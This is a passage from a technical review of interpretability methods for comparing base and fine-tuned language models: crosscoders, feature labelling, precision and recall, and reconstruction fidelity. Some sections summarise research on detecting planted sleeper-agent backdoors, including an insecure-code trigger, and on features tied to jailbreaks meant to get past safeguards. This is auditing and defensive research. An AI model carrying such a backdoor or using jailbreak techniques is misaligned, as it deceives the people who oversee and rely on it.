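Jiralerspong and Bricken took the opposite approach from designated shared features. Before training, their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only and shared features. Each model's activations pass only through its own features and the shared ones. The crosscoder fixes an A-only feature's decoder vector for model B at zero, so B's reconstruction error does not train the feature, and the feature does not have to compete by helping to reconstruct both models' activations.

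This design makes the relative decoder norm useless as evidence, because every feature in the reserved parts scores exactly 0 or 1 whether or not the other model has the concept. The loss also doesn't prevent the A-only and B-only parts from each learning a copy of the same shared concept, which would be another form of latent decoupling. Training fills the reserved parts with whatever reduces the error, so a test on two identical models, as described in a later section, is especially important here.

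The best evidence on whether the reserved features are real comes from a toy model with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each network. The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is likely in real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, and reserving space shortened the delay. But the dedicated-feature crosscoder generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that had been placed in the reserved space, and others matched no known concept.

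Minder and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they selected the most active features separately for each model within BatchTopK, which removed the advantage of shared features. The number of chat-only candidates rose, but the additional ones showed latent decoupling, and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not increase. They conclude that the preference for shared features partly protects against false exclusives. Their result comes from a base model and its chat version, which share most concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken's toy model contained known exclusive concepts, which may be why extra space helped there.

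Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false positives, arguing that for an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour, missing a feature is worse than checking a spurious one. To check exclusivity in real models, they devised a score that does not rely on the crosscoder. They first fit a linear map from model A's activations to model B's. They use it to translate a feature's decoder vector, steer A with the original vector and B with the translated one, and ask a language model to rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature whose effect does not carry over to B scores 5. Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to checking whether the other model represents the concept along a different direction.

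In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, features from the reserved parts received a score of 5 more often than the 500 features that looked most exclusive to each model in a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1. For shared features, the two designs gave almost the same scores. However, the test covered only features that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect, and a high score may reflect a poor linear map for that direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the test a proxy and say that most features in the reserved parts do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. The features found in the reserved parts also changed with retraining. The feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all five runs with different random seeds or amounts of reserved space, one for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and narrower features about Chinese politics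 appeared in two or three.

The method has not yet been shown to work on fine-tuned models. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", pairs of matching features classed as exclusive to each model, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also observed. Another modified crosscoder, *Delta-Crosscoder*, targets narrow fine-tuning and has a reported false-positive rate of zero. However, that rate counts a failure only when the method recovers no feature with a confirmed effect on behaviour for a given model, so it doesn't measure the share of exclusive features that are false.

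### New concepts and old concepts in new places

Latent Scaling can rule out many features wrongly labeled as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, but a feature that passes may still represent a concept the base model already had. If the base model represents refusal along a direction perpendicular to the candidate's decoder vector, its activations have no component along that vector and the ratio is zero. The rotated directions that Barez and colleagues warn about can pass the test in this way.

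A ratio of zero can also occur when fine-tuning makes the model use an existing direction on new inputs. The formula for $\beta$ multiplies every component of the target by the feature's activation $f_i$, so tokens where the feature is inactive don't affect the result. Suppose the base model uses a refusal direction on legal disclaimers, and fine-tuning makes the model use it on harmful requests as well. A crosscoder may learn a separate feature for the harmful requests. On those tokens, the base model's activations have no component along the direction, so both ratios are close to zero and the feature passes as absent from the base model. The test misses the base model's use of the direction on disclaimers because the feature is inactive there.

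A researcher can recover some of this evidence by measuring the base model's component along the decoder vector on tokens where the feature is inactive, or by looking for a base-only twin with the same direction. A variant called the tied crosscoder lets one feature have different activations in the two models. The standard test includes none of these. Minder and colleagues acknowledge as a significant limitation that a crosscoder has no way to distinguish a concept the model learned during chat training from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted.

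## Whether the feature responds to the concept in its label

The tests of whether a feature is absent from the base model use its activations and decoder vector, not its label, so a mislabeled feature can pass all of them. Suppose a researcher labels a new feature "deception" because its strongest examples are lies, but it actually responds to phrases such as "to be honest". Even if the feature is absent from the base model, it would be wrong to conclude that fine-tuning taught the model to deceive.

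### Precision, recall and the trouble with top examples

A selective feature is active when its concept is present and inactive otherwise. Precision measures how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and recall measures how often the feature is active when the concept is present:

$$\text{precision} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature active}), \qquad \text{recall} = P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{concept present}).$$

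A feature labelled "sarcasm" has low precision if it is also active on sincere praise, and low recall if it is active only on sarcasm about the weather. A feature with this label is active on 250 of 10,000 passages in this invented table.

| | Sarcastic passages | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Active, among the 20 strongest | 20 | 0 |
| Active, but more weakly | 30 | 200 |
| Inactive | 150 | 9,600 |

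The feature's precision is 50/250, or 20%, and its recall is 50/200, or 25%. Labellers often see only the strongest examples, and here the top 20 are all sarcastic. They leave out the 200 non-sarcastic passages where the feature is weakly active, which lower its precision, and the 150 sarcastic passages where it is inactive, which lower its recall.

Both rates change with the threshold for calling a feature active. If the researcher counts only activations as strong as the top 20, precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 10%. Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If the concept appears in a share $\pi$ of passages, and the feature is active on a share $r$ of those and a share $q$ of the rest, then

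$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}.$$

In the table, $\pi$ is 2%, $r$ is 25% and $q$ is about 2%. On a test set in which half of the passages are sarcastic, the same feature would have a precision of 92% instead of 20%.

Researchers also have to choose whether to count tokens or whole prompts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that mark the start and end of a user's or model's turn. Such a feature may respond to a question that ended a few tokens earlier, so its activation would be an error in a count of tokens but not in a count of prompts.

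### Automatic labels and detection scores

Crosscoders produce too many candidates for people to label by hand, so researchers often use a language model. Minder and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ten examples from each third of a feature's activation range, rather than only the strongest examples, and asked it to explain the feature. They then scored the explanation by detection, in which a language model reads the explanation and a set of new texts and tries to identify the texts that activate the feature.

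This task tests both sides of the feature's selectivity. The feature's precision falls when it is active on texts that do not fit the explanation, and its recall falls when it is inactive on texts that do. Random inactive texts rarely expose recall errors, because they seldom contain anything like the concept. Minder and colleagues therefore chose inactive texts that were close in meaning to the active ones, as measured by a separate model.

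The L1 crosscoder's false exclusives had the lowest detection scores, whereas the BatchTopK features scored about equally well whatever their Latent Scaling ratios. A good detection score therefore means only that the label predicts the feature's activation on the sampled texts, and is no evidence that the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model.

A high score also supports only the exact wording that the researchers tested. An explanation such as "first-person statements of what to do next" may predict a feature very well, but the score no longer applies if a researcher shortens the explanation to "planning", which also includes third-person and unstated plans.

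### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. One chat-only feature in the BatchTopK crosscoder reaches an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". If the feature represented fear, or questions in general, the two values should have been similar. The difference suggests that the feature's activation depends on whom the question is about.

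The verb changes from past to present along with the subject, so the pair is not quite minimal. Testing "When were people scared?" would separate the two changes. The activation of 15.7 is well above zero, so a label such as "questions about the model's own feelings" would be too narrow. Minder and colleagues describe the feature more broadly, as active on questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, and most strongly on questions about Gemma itself. That description fits both activations, but estimating precision and recall would take many pairs with different emotions and phrasings.

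Another comparison tests a label against a similar one. A chat model might refuse both a request for bomb-making instructions and an invitation to agree with a prejudice, so a general refusal feature should be active on both. One of the refusal-related features had an activation of 0 on a question about building a bomb and 47.9 on a statement of dislike for French people. Minder and colleagues label it as a detector of unethical content based on stereotypes, and the zero activation on the bomb question rules out the broader label "harmful requests".

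### How many features look relevant by chance

Even a careful reading of examples needs a base rate, because large dictionaries contain many features that seem to fit almost any theme. Bricken and colleagues' 2024 sleeper-agent study is an early demonstration. For each feature, Claude read 40 tokens from each of the 20 passages with the strongest activation, and flagged the feature if even one of the passages related to the planted behaviour.

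Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 moved features (12%) and about 20 of the 500 random ones (4%). At the random rate, it would have flagged about seven of the 169, so chance could account for a third of the apparent successes. At that same rate, about 10,000 of the 256,000 features in the whole dictionary would look relevant to the sleeper agent.

Claude flagged 17% of the moved features and 4% of the random ones in a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, and 8% and 4% in a larger model with the same flaw. In the control experiment, which had no planted behaviour, it flagged 17% of the moved features and 3% of the random ones. The rate for moved features was therefore almost six times the random rate in the control, compared with three times in the main experiment. Comparing against a random sample from the dictionary corrects for how common the theme is, but not for the training data's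 own tendency to move features towards it. A later section describes how researchers can also use models with planted behaviours to measure a noise floor for such scores.

Labels based on excerpts can also miss relevant features. In the larger model, the feature that stood out most was active on an instruction to put code inside XML tags. The sleeper agent's trigger came just before that instruction, outside the excerpt, and Claude did not flag the feature. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method has high sensitivity but low specificity.

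### Testing supposed reasoning features

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and several research groups have reported SAE features for this reasoning. The groups usually pick features that are much more active on reasoning text than on other text. But reasoning text is also full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature for these words would be picked too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (January 2026) tried to distinguish features for reasoning from features for these words.

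They require a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive when other text merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and to remain active when someone rewords the reasoning. The second requirement is a demanding test of precision, and the third is a demanding test of recall.

To select candidates, they took 1,000 texts from a reasoning corpus and 1,000 from general web text, cut into pieces of 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation on each piece and ranked features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

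$$d = \frac{\bar a^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a^{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Ma and colleagues took the top 100 features as candidates and repeated this in 22 configurations. Fourteen paired each of two reasoning corpora with seven choices of model and layer, six used three further models, and two ranked the features by other measures.

In the injection test, the researchers took three of the tokens on which a candidate feature had its highest average activation and inserted them into web text. They put the tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or used them to replace other words. They also inserted short sequences of tokens. For each method they compared 500 altered pieces of text with 500 unaltered ones, and they classified the feature by the method with the largest effect size, $d$. A $d$ of at least 0.8 counts as large, 0.5 as medium and 0.2 as small.

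In the 14 main configurations, injection raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates by at least a small effect. In the other eight, the range was 43% to 96%. The table gives the number of candidates affected, out of 100, for each reasoning corpus, s1K (hard mathematics problems) and General Inquiry (questions from many fields).

| Model and layer | s1K: large effect | s1K: any effect | General Inquiry: large effect | General Inquiry: any effect |
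|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66 | 89 | 39 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 45 | 33 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 77 | 25 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37 | 83 | 26 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2 | 56 | 1 | 43 |

Sampling noise cannot explain the counts. With 500 pieces on each side, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so even the small-effect threshold is more than three standard errors from zero. But the headline range includes both features that a few injected words strongly activate and features that those words barely affect. In Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, the model and layer that Minder and colleagues used for their main crosscoders, almost no candidate showed a large effect. In Gemma 3 12B, injecting the words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text.

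Injection had no effect on some candidate features. Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of these per configuration to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which proposed what each feature might detect and then tried to build two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that fitted the proposed pattern, and paraphrases of the reasoning text that had activated the feature most. Non-reasoning text counted as a success if the feature's activation reached half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds.

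Gemini examined 248 features in the main configurations and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. One feature was active on step-by-step arithmetic, such as multiplying 63 by 400 in two stages, and strongly active on instructions for packing china that included wrapping the plates separately. It was inactive on a plainer account of a similar calculation. Gemini classified it as a detector of words for handling things one at a time.

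### Why sparse dictionaries favour surface cues

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such results. They write an activation during reasoning as

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The random part stands for the many forms that a piece of reasoning can take. They assume a dictionary with a perfect decoder vector for each direction, so that any loss comes from the pressure towards sparsity.

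With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the optimal feature activation for each direction is the true component reduced by $\lambda/2$, or zero if the component is smaller than that. The same rule caused complete shrinkage in crosscoders. The cue has one large component and keeps $a - \lambda/2$. The reasoning is spread over $k-1$ components with a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so most of them fall below the limit. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of what remains is at most

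$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

For example, suppose $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and the reasoning spreads over 100 directions. The cue then keeps 75% of its strength. The typical reasoning component is 0.1, well below the limit of 0.25, and with $u = 2.5$ the dictionary keeps at most 1.4% of the reasoning part's squared length. The surviving features would separate reasoning from other text very well while representing almost nothing except the cue.

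A similar bound applies to dictionaries that keep only the $K$ largest features. With 1,000 directions and five active features, they recover at most about 9% of the reasoning part. Switching from L1 to BatchTopK removes most false exclusives but is unlikely to remove this bias.

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If the model represented "I am now reasoning" along the same direction in every case, the dictionary could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore explains how a dictionary can keep a cue instead of reasoning when reasoning is spread across many directions, but not whether reasoning is spread out in real models. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

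### What this means for a reasoning model and its base

The experiments compare two kinds of text, not two models, but the same confound arises in model diffing if researchers run each model on its own answers. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces teaches a model their vocabulary along with whatever skill they contain, so the two sets of answers differ in vocabulary.

Running both models on identical text removes that difference, but the reasoning model has still learned to write "wait" much more often than its base. It may therefore have a new feature for producing this word. Such a feature could be absent from the base model and pass Latent Scaling, yet represent only the cue word. Gemini examined 40 of the candidate features from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model in the table that was fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and found no genuine reasoning feature. A diffing study that reports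 a reasoning feature therefore needs to show that cue words alone do not activate it and that it still activates when the reasoning is reworded.

A defender of a reasoning feature could reply that the search for counterexamples shows that failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are. A feature with 95% precision on ordinary text could still fail when a language model has dozens of attempts to find a counterexample. Ma and colleagues also report no positive control, meaning a feature already known to represent some high-level concept, so it is unclear whether any feature could pass.

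The counterexamples are open to dispute. In one, the original text describes someone working out how to answer a question about AI research, while the paraphrase only states which trends are important. The paraphrase drops the deliberation as well as the wording, so a reasoning feature should be inactive on it. Instructions for packing china, another counterexample, are arguably a kind of planning. These objections weaken the verdict that none of the 248 features is genuine, but they do not explain away the injection results or provide positive evidence for a reasoning label.

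Ma and colleagues concede that they tested only single features, so reasoning could still be spread across many features, or a feature could respond to a mixture of cues and reasoning. Anyone who defends the features on these grounds has to give up the claim that one feature represents reasoning, and should test the group of features instead.

There is also evidence that candidates differ in degree. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure how much context a feature depends on. For every position $t$ in the preceding text, they calculate how strongly a small change to that token's input vector would change the feature's activation. They scale these influences so that the shares $p(t)$ add up to 1, and take the entropy:

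$$H = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t).$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if one token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens have equal influence. Lin and colleagues repeated the injection test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and compared features that responded strongly to injected tokens with features that did not. When they randomly paired one feature from each group, the feature that did not respond had the higher entropy in 73% to 84% of pairs, depending on the layer and dictionary. The average difference was small. In layer 19, the features that responded averaged 4.38 bits and the others averaged 4.68.

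Their paraphrase test also gives a score, which is more informative than a pass or fail. They measure how much of a feature's activation remains after a paraphrase, and subtract how much remains when they shuffle the original tokens. A positive score means that the feature depends more on meaning than on the particular words. The scores rose only weakly with entropy, with a correlation of 0.27 across 96 features. Such measurements can support the argument that some candidates are more than word detectors, but dependence on a wide context does not show that a feature represents reasoning.

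Lin and colleagues applied the same measure to a reproduced set of 25 features that another group had selected by comparing plain harmful requests with the same requests inside a jailbreak, a wrapper of text meant to get past a model's safeguards. Of these features, 21 were active almost only on the first token of the plain request and had an entropy of zero. They indicated token position, so the label "harmful intent" would be wrong, although the selection method suggests it. Steering with these 21 features still raised the model's success in resisting one type of jailbreak from 51% to 91%, so a useful effect on behaviour does not confirm a label.

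### Contrastive tests in models that process images

Images allow a cleaner test because researchers can change the words and the content separately. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, the stage-wise study of language models that have learned to process images, kept features that were active on visual questions and whose decoder vectors were in the quarter that had rotated the most. It then searched these for features related to spatial relations, reading text in images, and unsafe requests.

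For each feature $f$, they compared the share of tokens on which it was active in a target dataset, $p_f^{\text{target}}$, with the share in a set of general visual questions, $p_f^{\text{general}}$. A candidate needed a difference of at least 0.05 and an odds ratio of at least 3:

$$\text{OR}_f = \frac{p_f^{\text{target}} / (1 - p_f^{\text{target}})}{p_f^{\text{general}} / (1 - p_f^{\text{general}})}.$$

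They also used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. Tokens from the same question are not independent, so the test probably overstates the evidence.

A feature that is active on 10% of target tokens and 3% of general ones meets both limits, with a difference of 0.07 and an odds ratio of 3.6, but its precision can still be low. If spatial questions supply 5% of the tokens in ordinary use and the feature is as active on all other questions as on the general set, only about 15% of its activations will fall on spatial questions. The odds ratio is also a weak test because it becomes infinite when a feature is active on every target case, however active it is elsewhere. When the team trained an SAE from scratch on one image-capable model, the ten features with the highest odds ratios were active on every sample of the spatial test,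 and removing them did not reduce the model's accuracy on spatial questions.

The contrast was also one of wording, because the team had built the spatial dataset by searching for questions with words such as "left" and "above". To filter out features that only detect these words, they kept the images but replaced the questions with neutral ones, such as a request to describe how the items are arranged. About 60% of the spatial candidates remained active, so roughly 40% had depended on the original wording. The neutral request still concerns arrangement, so a feature that responds to spatial requests might stay active. The team addressed this possibility with the reverse test, in which they kept the text fixed and changed the image, and average activation fell in all three domains.

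In PaliGemma 2, removing features chosen by the contrast alone lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on spatial questions and 25.9 points on general visual questions, so these features were not specific to spatial relations. Removing features that passed all the filters lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on spatial questions and 0.1 points on general ones.

The team used GPT-4o-mini to label the features and scored each label on held-out examples with F1, which combines both sides of selectivity:

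$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A feature labelled as responding to the direction objects face scored 0.8. The invented sarcasm feature, with its perfect top 20, would score 0.22.

### Held-out data and look-alike negatives

Searching a large dictionary for a concept will almost always turn up a feature that seems to match. At a 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 unrelated features will seem to be associated with any given concept, and the strongest of these associations may look convincing. Researchers therefore need to measure selectivity on data they didn't use to choose the feature or write its label.

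*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) shows how strict such a procedure can be. The team trained an SAE with 1,024 features on a physics model that reconstructs the paths of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They divided a million simulated events into separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstructions, finding candidate features, validating them and testing their causal effects. They could check labels without a judge because properties such as brightness, unlike most concepts in text, have exact values.

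The team's strongest candidate feature seemed to detect clean events, in which little of the signal resembles noise. On the validation set, it was more active on a bright, clean event than on a dim, noisy one in 91% of random pairs. But clean events in this dataset also tend to be brighter and to contain different numbers of light pulses. When the team compared only events that matched on such properties, the figure fell as low as 79%, still above their threshold. Among clean events alone, the feature was more active on the bright event than on the dim one in 82% of pairs, so the team changed its label from "clean" to "bright and clean". Most of the weaker candidates failed this test.

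The equivalent for a language model is a set of negative examples that match the positive ones in everything except the concept. For a candidate labelled "refusal", these might include apologies, legal disclaimers, quoted refusals and polite answers to harmless questions about dangerous subjects. Using random web text instead would make almost any refusal feature look selective. Changing the comparison population can also change which features a researcher selects, as it did in an insider-threat audit described in a later section.

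A label can also hold for only one dictionary. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained their SAE four times from different random starting points. A feature like the bright-and-clean one appeared in all four runs and passed validation in three. The feature for noisy events passed in only one run, although similar features appeared in the others.

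## How well the dictionary reconstructs what fine-tuning changed

A candidate feature can be absent from the base model and accurately labeled, yet account for very little of what fine-tuning changed. A diffing method lists only the changes that its dictionary represents. Other changes remain in the reconstruction error, which has no features to label, so the list of candidates will be incomplete if the dictionary reconstructs the changes poorly.

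### The usual measures

The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2}.$$

FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that always returns the mean. Many papers give the fraction of variance explained instead, which is $1 - \text{FVU}$.

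A dictionary can lower its error by using more features on each token, so researchers report FVU together with the average number of active features ($L_0$). They also count dead features, which waste entries because they are never or almost never active. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 entries. On held-out text, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88.1% of the variance in the base model and 87.0% in the chat model. The L1 crosscoder explained 83.6% and 84.9%, respectively, and 7.8% of its features were dead after the first of two passes through the training data.

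Variance treats all directions alike, although some matter much more than others to the model's output. Researchers therefore also put the reconstruction into the running model in place of the activation and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. They often convert it into a score called loss recovered:

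$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss with the original activation, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with a vector of zeros. The score makes the dictionary look better than it is because zeros raise the loss so much. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) call this baseline very unrealistic. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, they measured a clean loss of 1.70 and a loss of 10.37 with zeros, so a dictionary that raised the loss by about half, to 2.57, would still recover 90%.

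A good score also leaves open whether the reconstruction error contains useful information of its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, therefore test both parts of the activation. To see whether the reconstruction is sufficient for a task, they replace the activation with it and measure the drop in performance. To see whether it is necessary, they keep only the average activation and the error:

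$$h' = \bar h + (h - \hat h).$$

If performance falls as far as it does with the average activation alone, the error contributes nothing to the task.

### A good fit to both models can miss the difference

These measures concern one model at a time, whereas model diffing depends on a difference that may be very small. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* compared Gemma 3 1B before and after training on four separate tasks. In all three layers studied, the average cosine similarity between the old and new activations never fell below 0.96. If two activations each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.96, the squared length of their difference is

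$$\lVert h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.96 = 0.08.$$

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs both activations as the point halfway between them. Its error in each model is half the difference, with a squared length of $0.08/4 = 0.02$. The dictionary therefore captures 98% of each activation's squared length but none of the difference. FVU subtracts the mean first, so the exact percentages would vary, but a dictionary could still reconstruct both activations well and miss the difference between them.

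Fidelity to the difference needs its own measure. If $\Delta h = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$ is the actual difference and $\Delta \hat h = \hat h^{\text{ft}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}$ the reconstructed one, then

$$\text{FVU}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \Delta h_i - \Delta \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \Delta h_i - \overline{\Delta h} \rVert^2}.$$

In the example of the halfway point, nothing of the difference survives, so $\text{FVU}_\Delta$ is at least 1.

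The error in the reconstructed difference is $\varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}$, the reconstruction error on the fine-tuned model minus the error on the base model. If a dictionary makes the same error on both models, the errors cancel, and even a mediocre dictionary can reproduce the difference exactly. If the errors are unrelated, their squared lengths add. Two unrelated squared errors of 0.12 each, similar to the share that the BatchTopK crosscoder left unexplained, would give a squared error of 0.24, three times the squared length of the difference in the example. How well a dictionary reconstructs each model is therefore almost no guide to how well it reconstructs the difference.

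A crosscoder also has little incentive to reconstruct a small difference. Its reconstruction loss is the sum of the two squared errors, which can be rewritten as

$$\lVert \varepsilon^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \varepsilon^{\text{ft}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \varepsilon^{\text{ft}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}} \rVert^2.$$

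The loss gives equal weight to errors in the sum of the two activations and errors in their difference. But in the example the sum has a squared length of 3.92 and the difference 0.08, so reconstructing the sum, which reflects what the models share, can reduce the loss 49 times as much as reconstructing the difference. Of the two designs Kumar compared, only the difference SAE directly minimises the numerator of $\text{FVU}_\Delta$. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, which adds a loss term for the difference, ordinary crosscoders fail on subtle changes because their objectives are not sensitive enough.

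A dictionary with a good overall score can still leave out an important concept. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small for a task in which the model must identify which of two named people receives an object. When two relevant concepts were present in the same activations, the SAEs tended to learn only the larger one, even if it was just slightly larger. They call this feature occlusion and reproduced it in toy models. In a fine-tuned model, a new concept that usually appears with a slightly stronger old one could be missing from the dictionary for the same reason.

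### Running the chat model on modified base activations

Minder and colleagues measured how much of the behavioural difference between the Gemma 2 2B models their crosscoders had captured. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set of features $S$, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

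If the added features contain everything that matters about chat training at that layer, this hybrid should make the same predictions as the chat model.

To compare the predictions they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a hybrid that gives probability $p_{\text{hyb}}(t)$ to each possible next token $t$, and a chat model that gives it $p_{\text{chat}}(t)$, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_t p_{\text{hyb}}(t) \ln \frac{p_{\text{hyb}}(t)}{p_{\text{chat}}(t)}.$$

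The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the chat model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the hybrid gives each 0.5, the divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$.

The test used 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset and responses written by the chat model. Three conditions divide the difference between the models.

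| Condition | Activation given to the later layers | What it adds to the base activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | $h^{\text{base}}$ | Nothing |
| All | $h^{\text{base}} + \Delta \hat h$ | The part of the difference that the crosscoder reconstructs |
| Error | $h^{\text{base}} + (\Delta h - \Delta \hat h)$ | The part that the crosscoder misses |

Adding both parts would restore the chat activation exactly and bring the divergence to zero. Compared with None, the All condition reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The early tokens matter because the divergence there was more than three times the average over full responses. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders reduced the divergence by almost the same amounts, so the many false exclusives in the L1 dictionary did not make its total reconstruction less useful.

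Relative decoder norm separated the more useful features from the less useful ones in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms from each dictionary and added either the top or the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. For L1, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse. When they ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

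This is good evidence that the ranking picks out features that matter to the chat model's behaviour, though the formula may exaggerate the gap. The formula adds a feature's full chat decoder vector even if the base activation already contains part of that feature. If a feature's base vector is 40% as long as its chat vector, the formula would overshoot by 40%. The bottom half contains the features with relatively longer base vectors, so overshooting would hurt its results more.

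### Copying the chat activation at template tokens

Minder and colleagues also ran the hybrid without a dictionary, giving it the complete chat activation at template tokens and the base activation everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the early tokens, equal to or slightly better than the result for the most chat-specific half of the features. A few positions can affect the whole response because attention in later layers copies information from template tokens to every response token.

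The model predicts the first token of a response at the position of the last template token. At that position the hybrid has the chat model's own activation, so the divergence would be almost zero. To keep the comparison fair, Minder and colleagues left out the first token in every condition, so their nine early tokens are the second to the tenth.

Copying a complete activation is a much stronger intervention than adding selected features, so the features can still be useful. However, the result makes a fall in divergence weaker evidence that a particular concept matters. A feature that is active mainly on template tokens may owe some of its effect to its position, which a researcher can check by adding a different vector at the same tokens. Even copying the complete activations left a substantial part of the divergence, so chat behaviour does not depend on template tokens alone.

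Reconstruction scores should also be reported separately for template tokens, because an average over all tokens can hide a poor fit at a few important ones. Another group had trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two models without Gemma's chat template. Of its 16,384 features, 265 (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder trained by Minder and colleagues. Minder and colleagues suggest that both the missing template and the smaller dictionary could explain the lower percentage.

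### Behaviour in the reconstruction error

On the early tokens, the Error condition left more than twice as much divergence as the All condition. But over full responses, it reduced the divergence slightly more than All did, in both crosscoders. So the crosscoders had captured much of what shapes the start of the chat model's responses, but over the whole response, the part their features left out was at least as useful as the part they captured. Minder and colleagues repeated the test for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens from another set of conversations, with responses that Gemma had not written, and got similar results.

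The two reductions over full responses add up to more than 100%, so 59% is not the share of the change that the crosscoder explains. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the chat activation. If a crosscoder reconstructed exactly half of every difference vector, adding that half would leave half the distance and a quarter of the divergence. Adding only the other half, the error, would do the same, so each reduction would be 75%. If the two parts affected independent aspects of the predictions, the reductions would add up to 100%. A higher total suggests that the reconstruction and the error push the predictions partly in the same direction, as they would if the crosscoder had captured some changes at less than full strength. The quadratic approximation may not hold well for changes as large as those between a base and a chat model.

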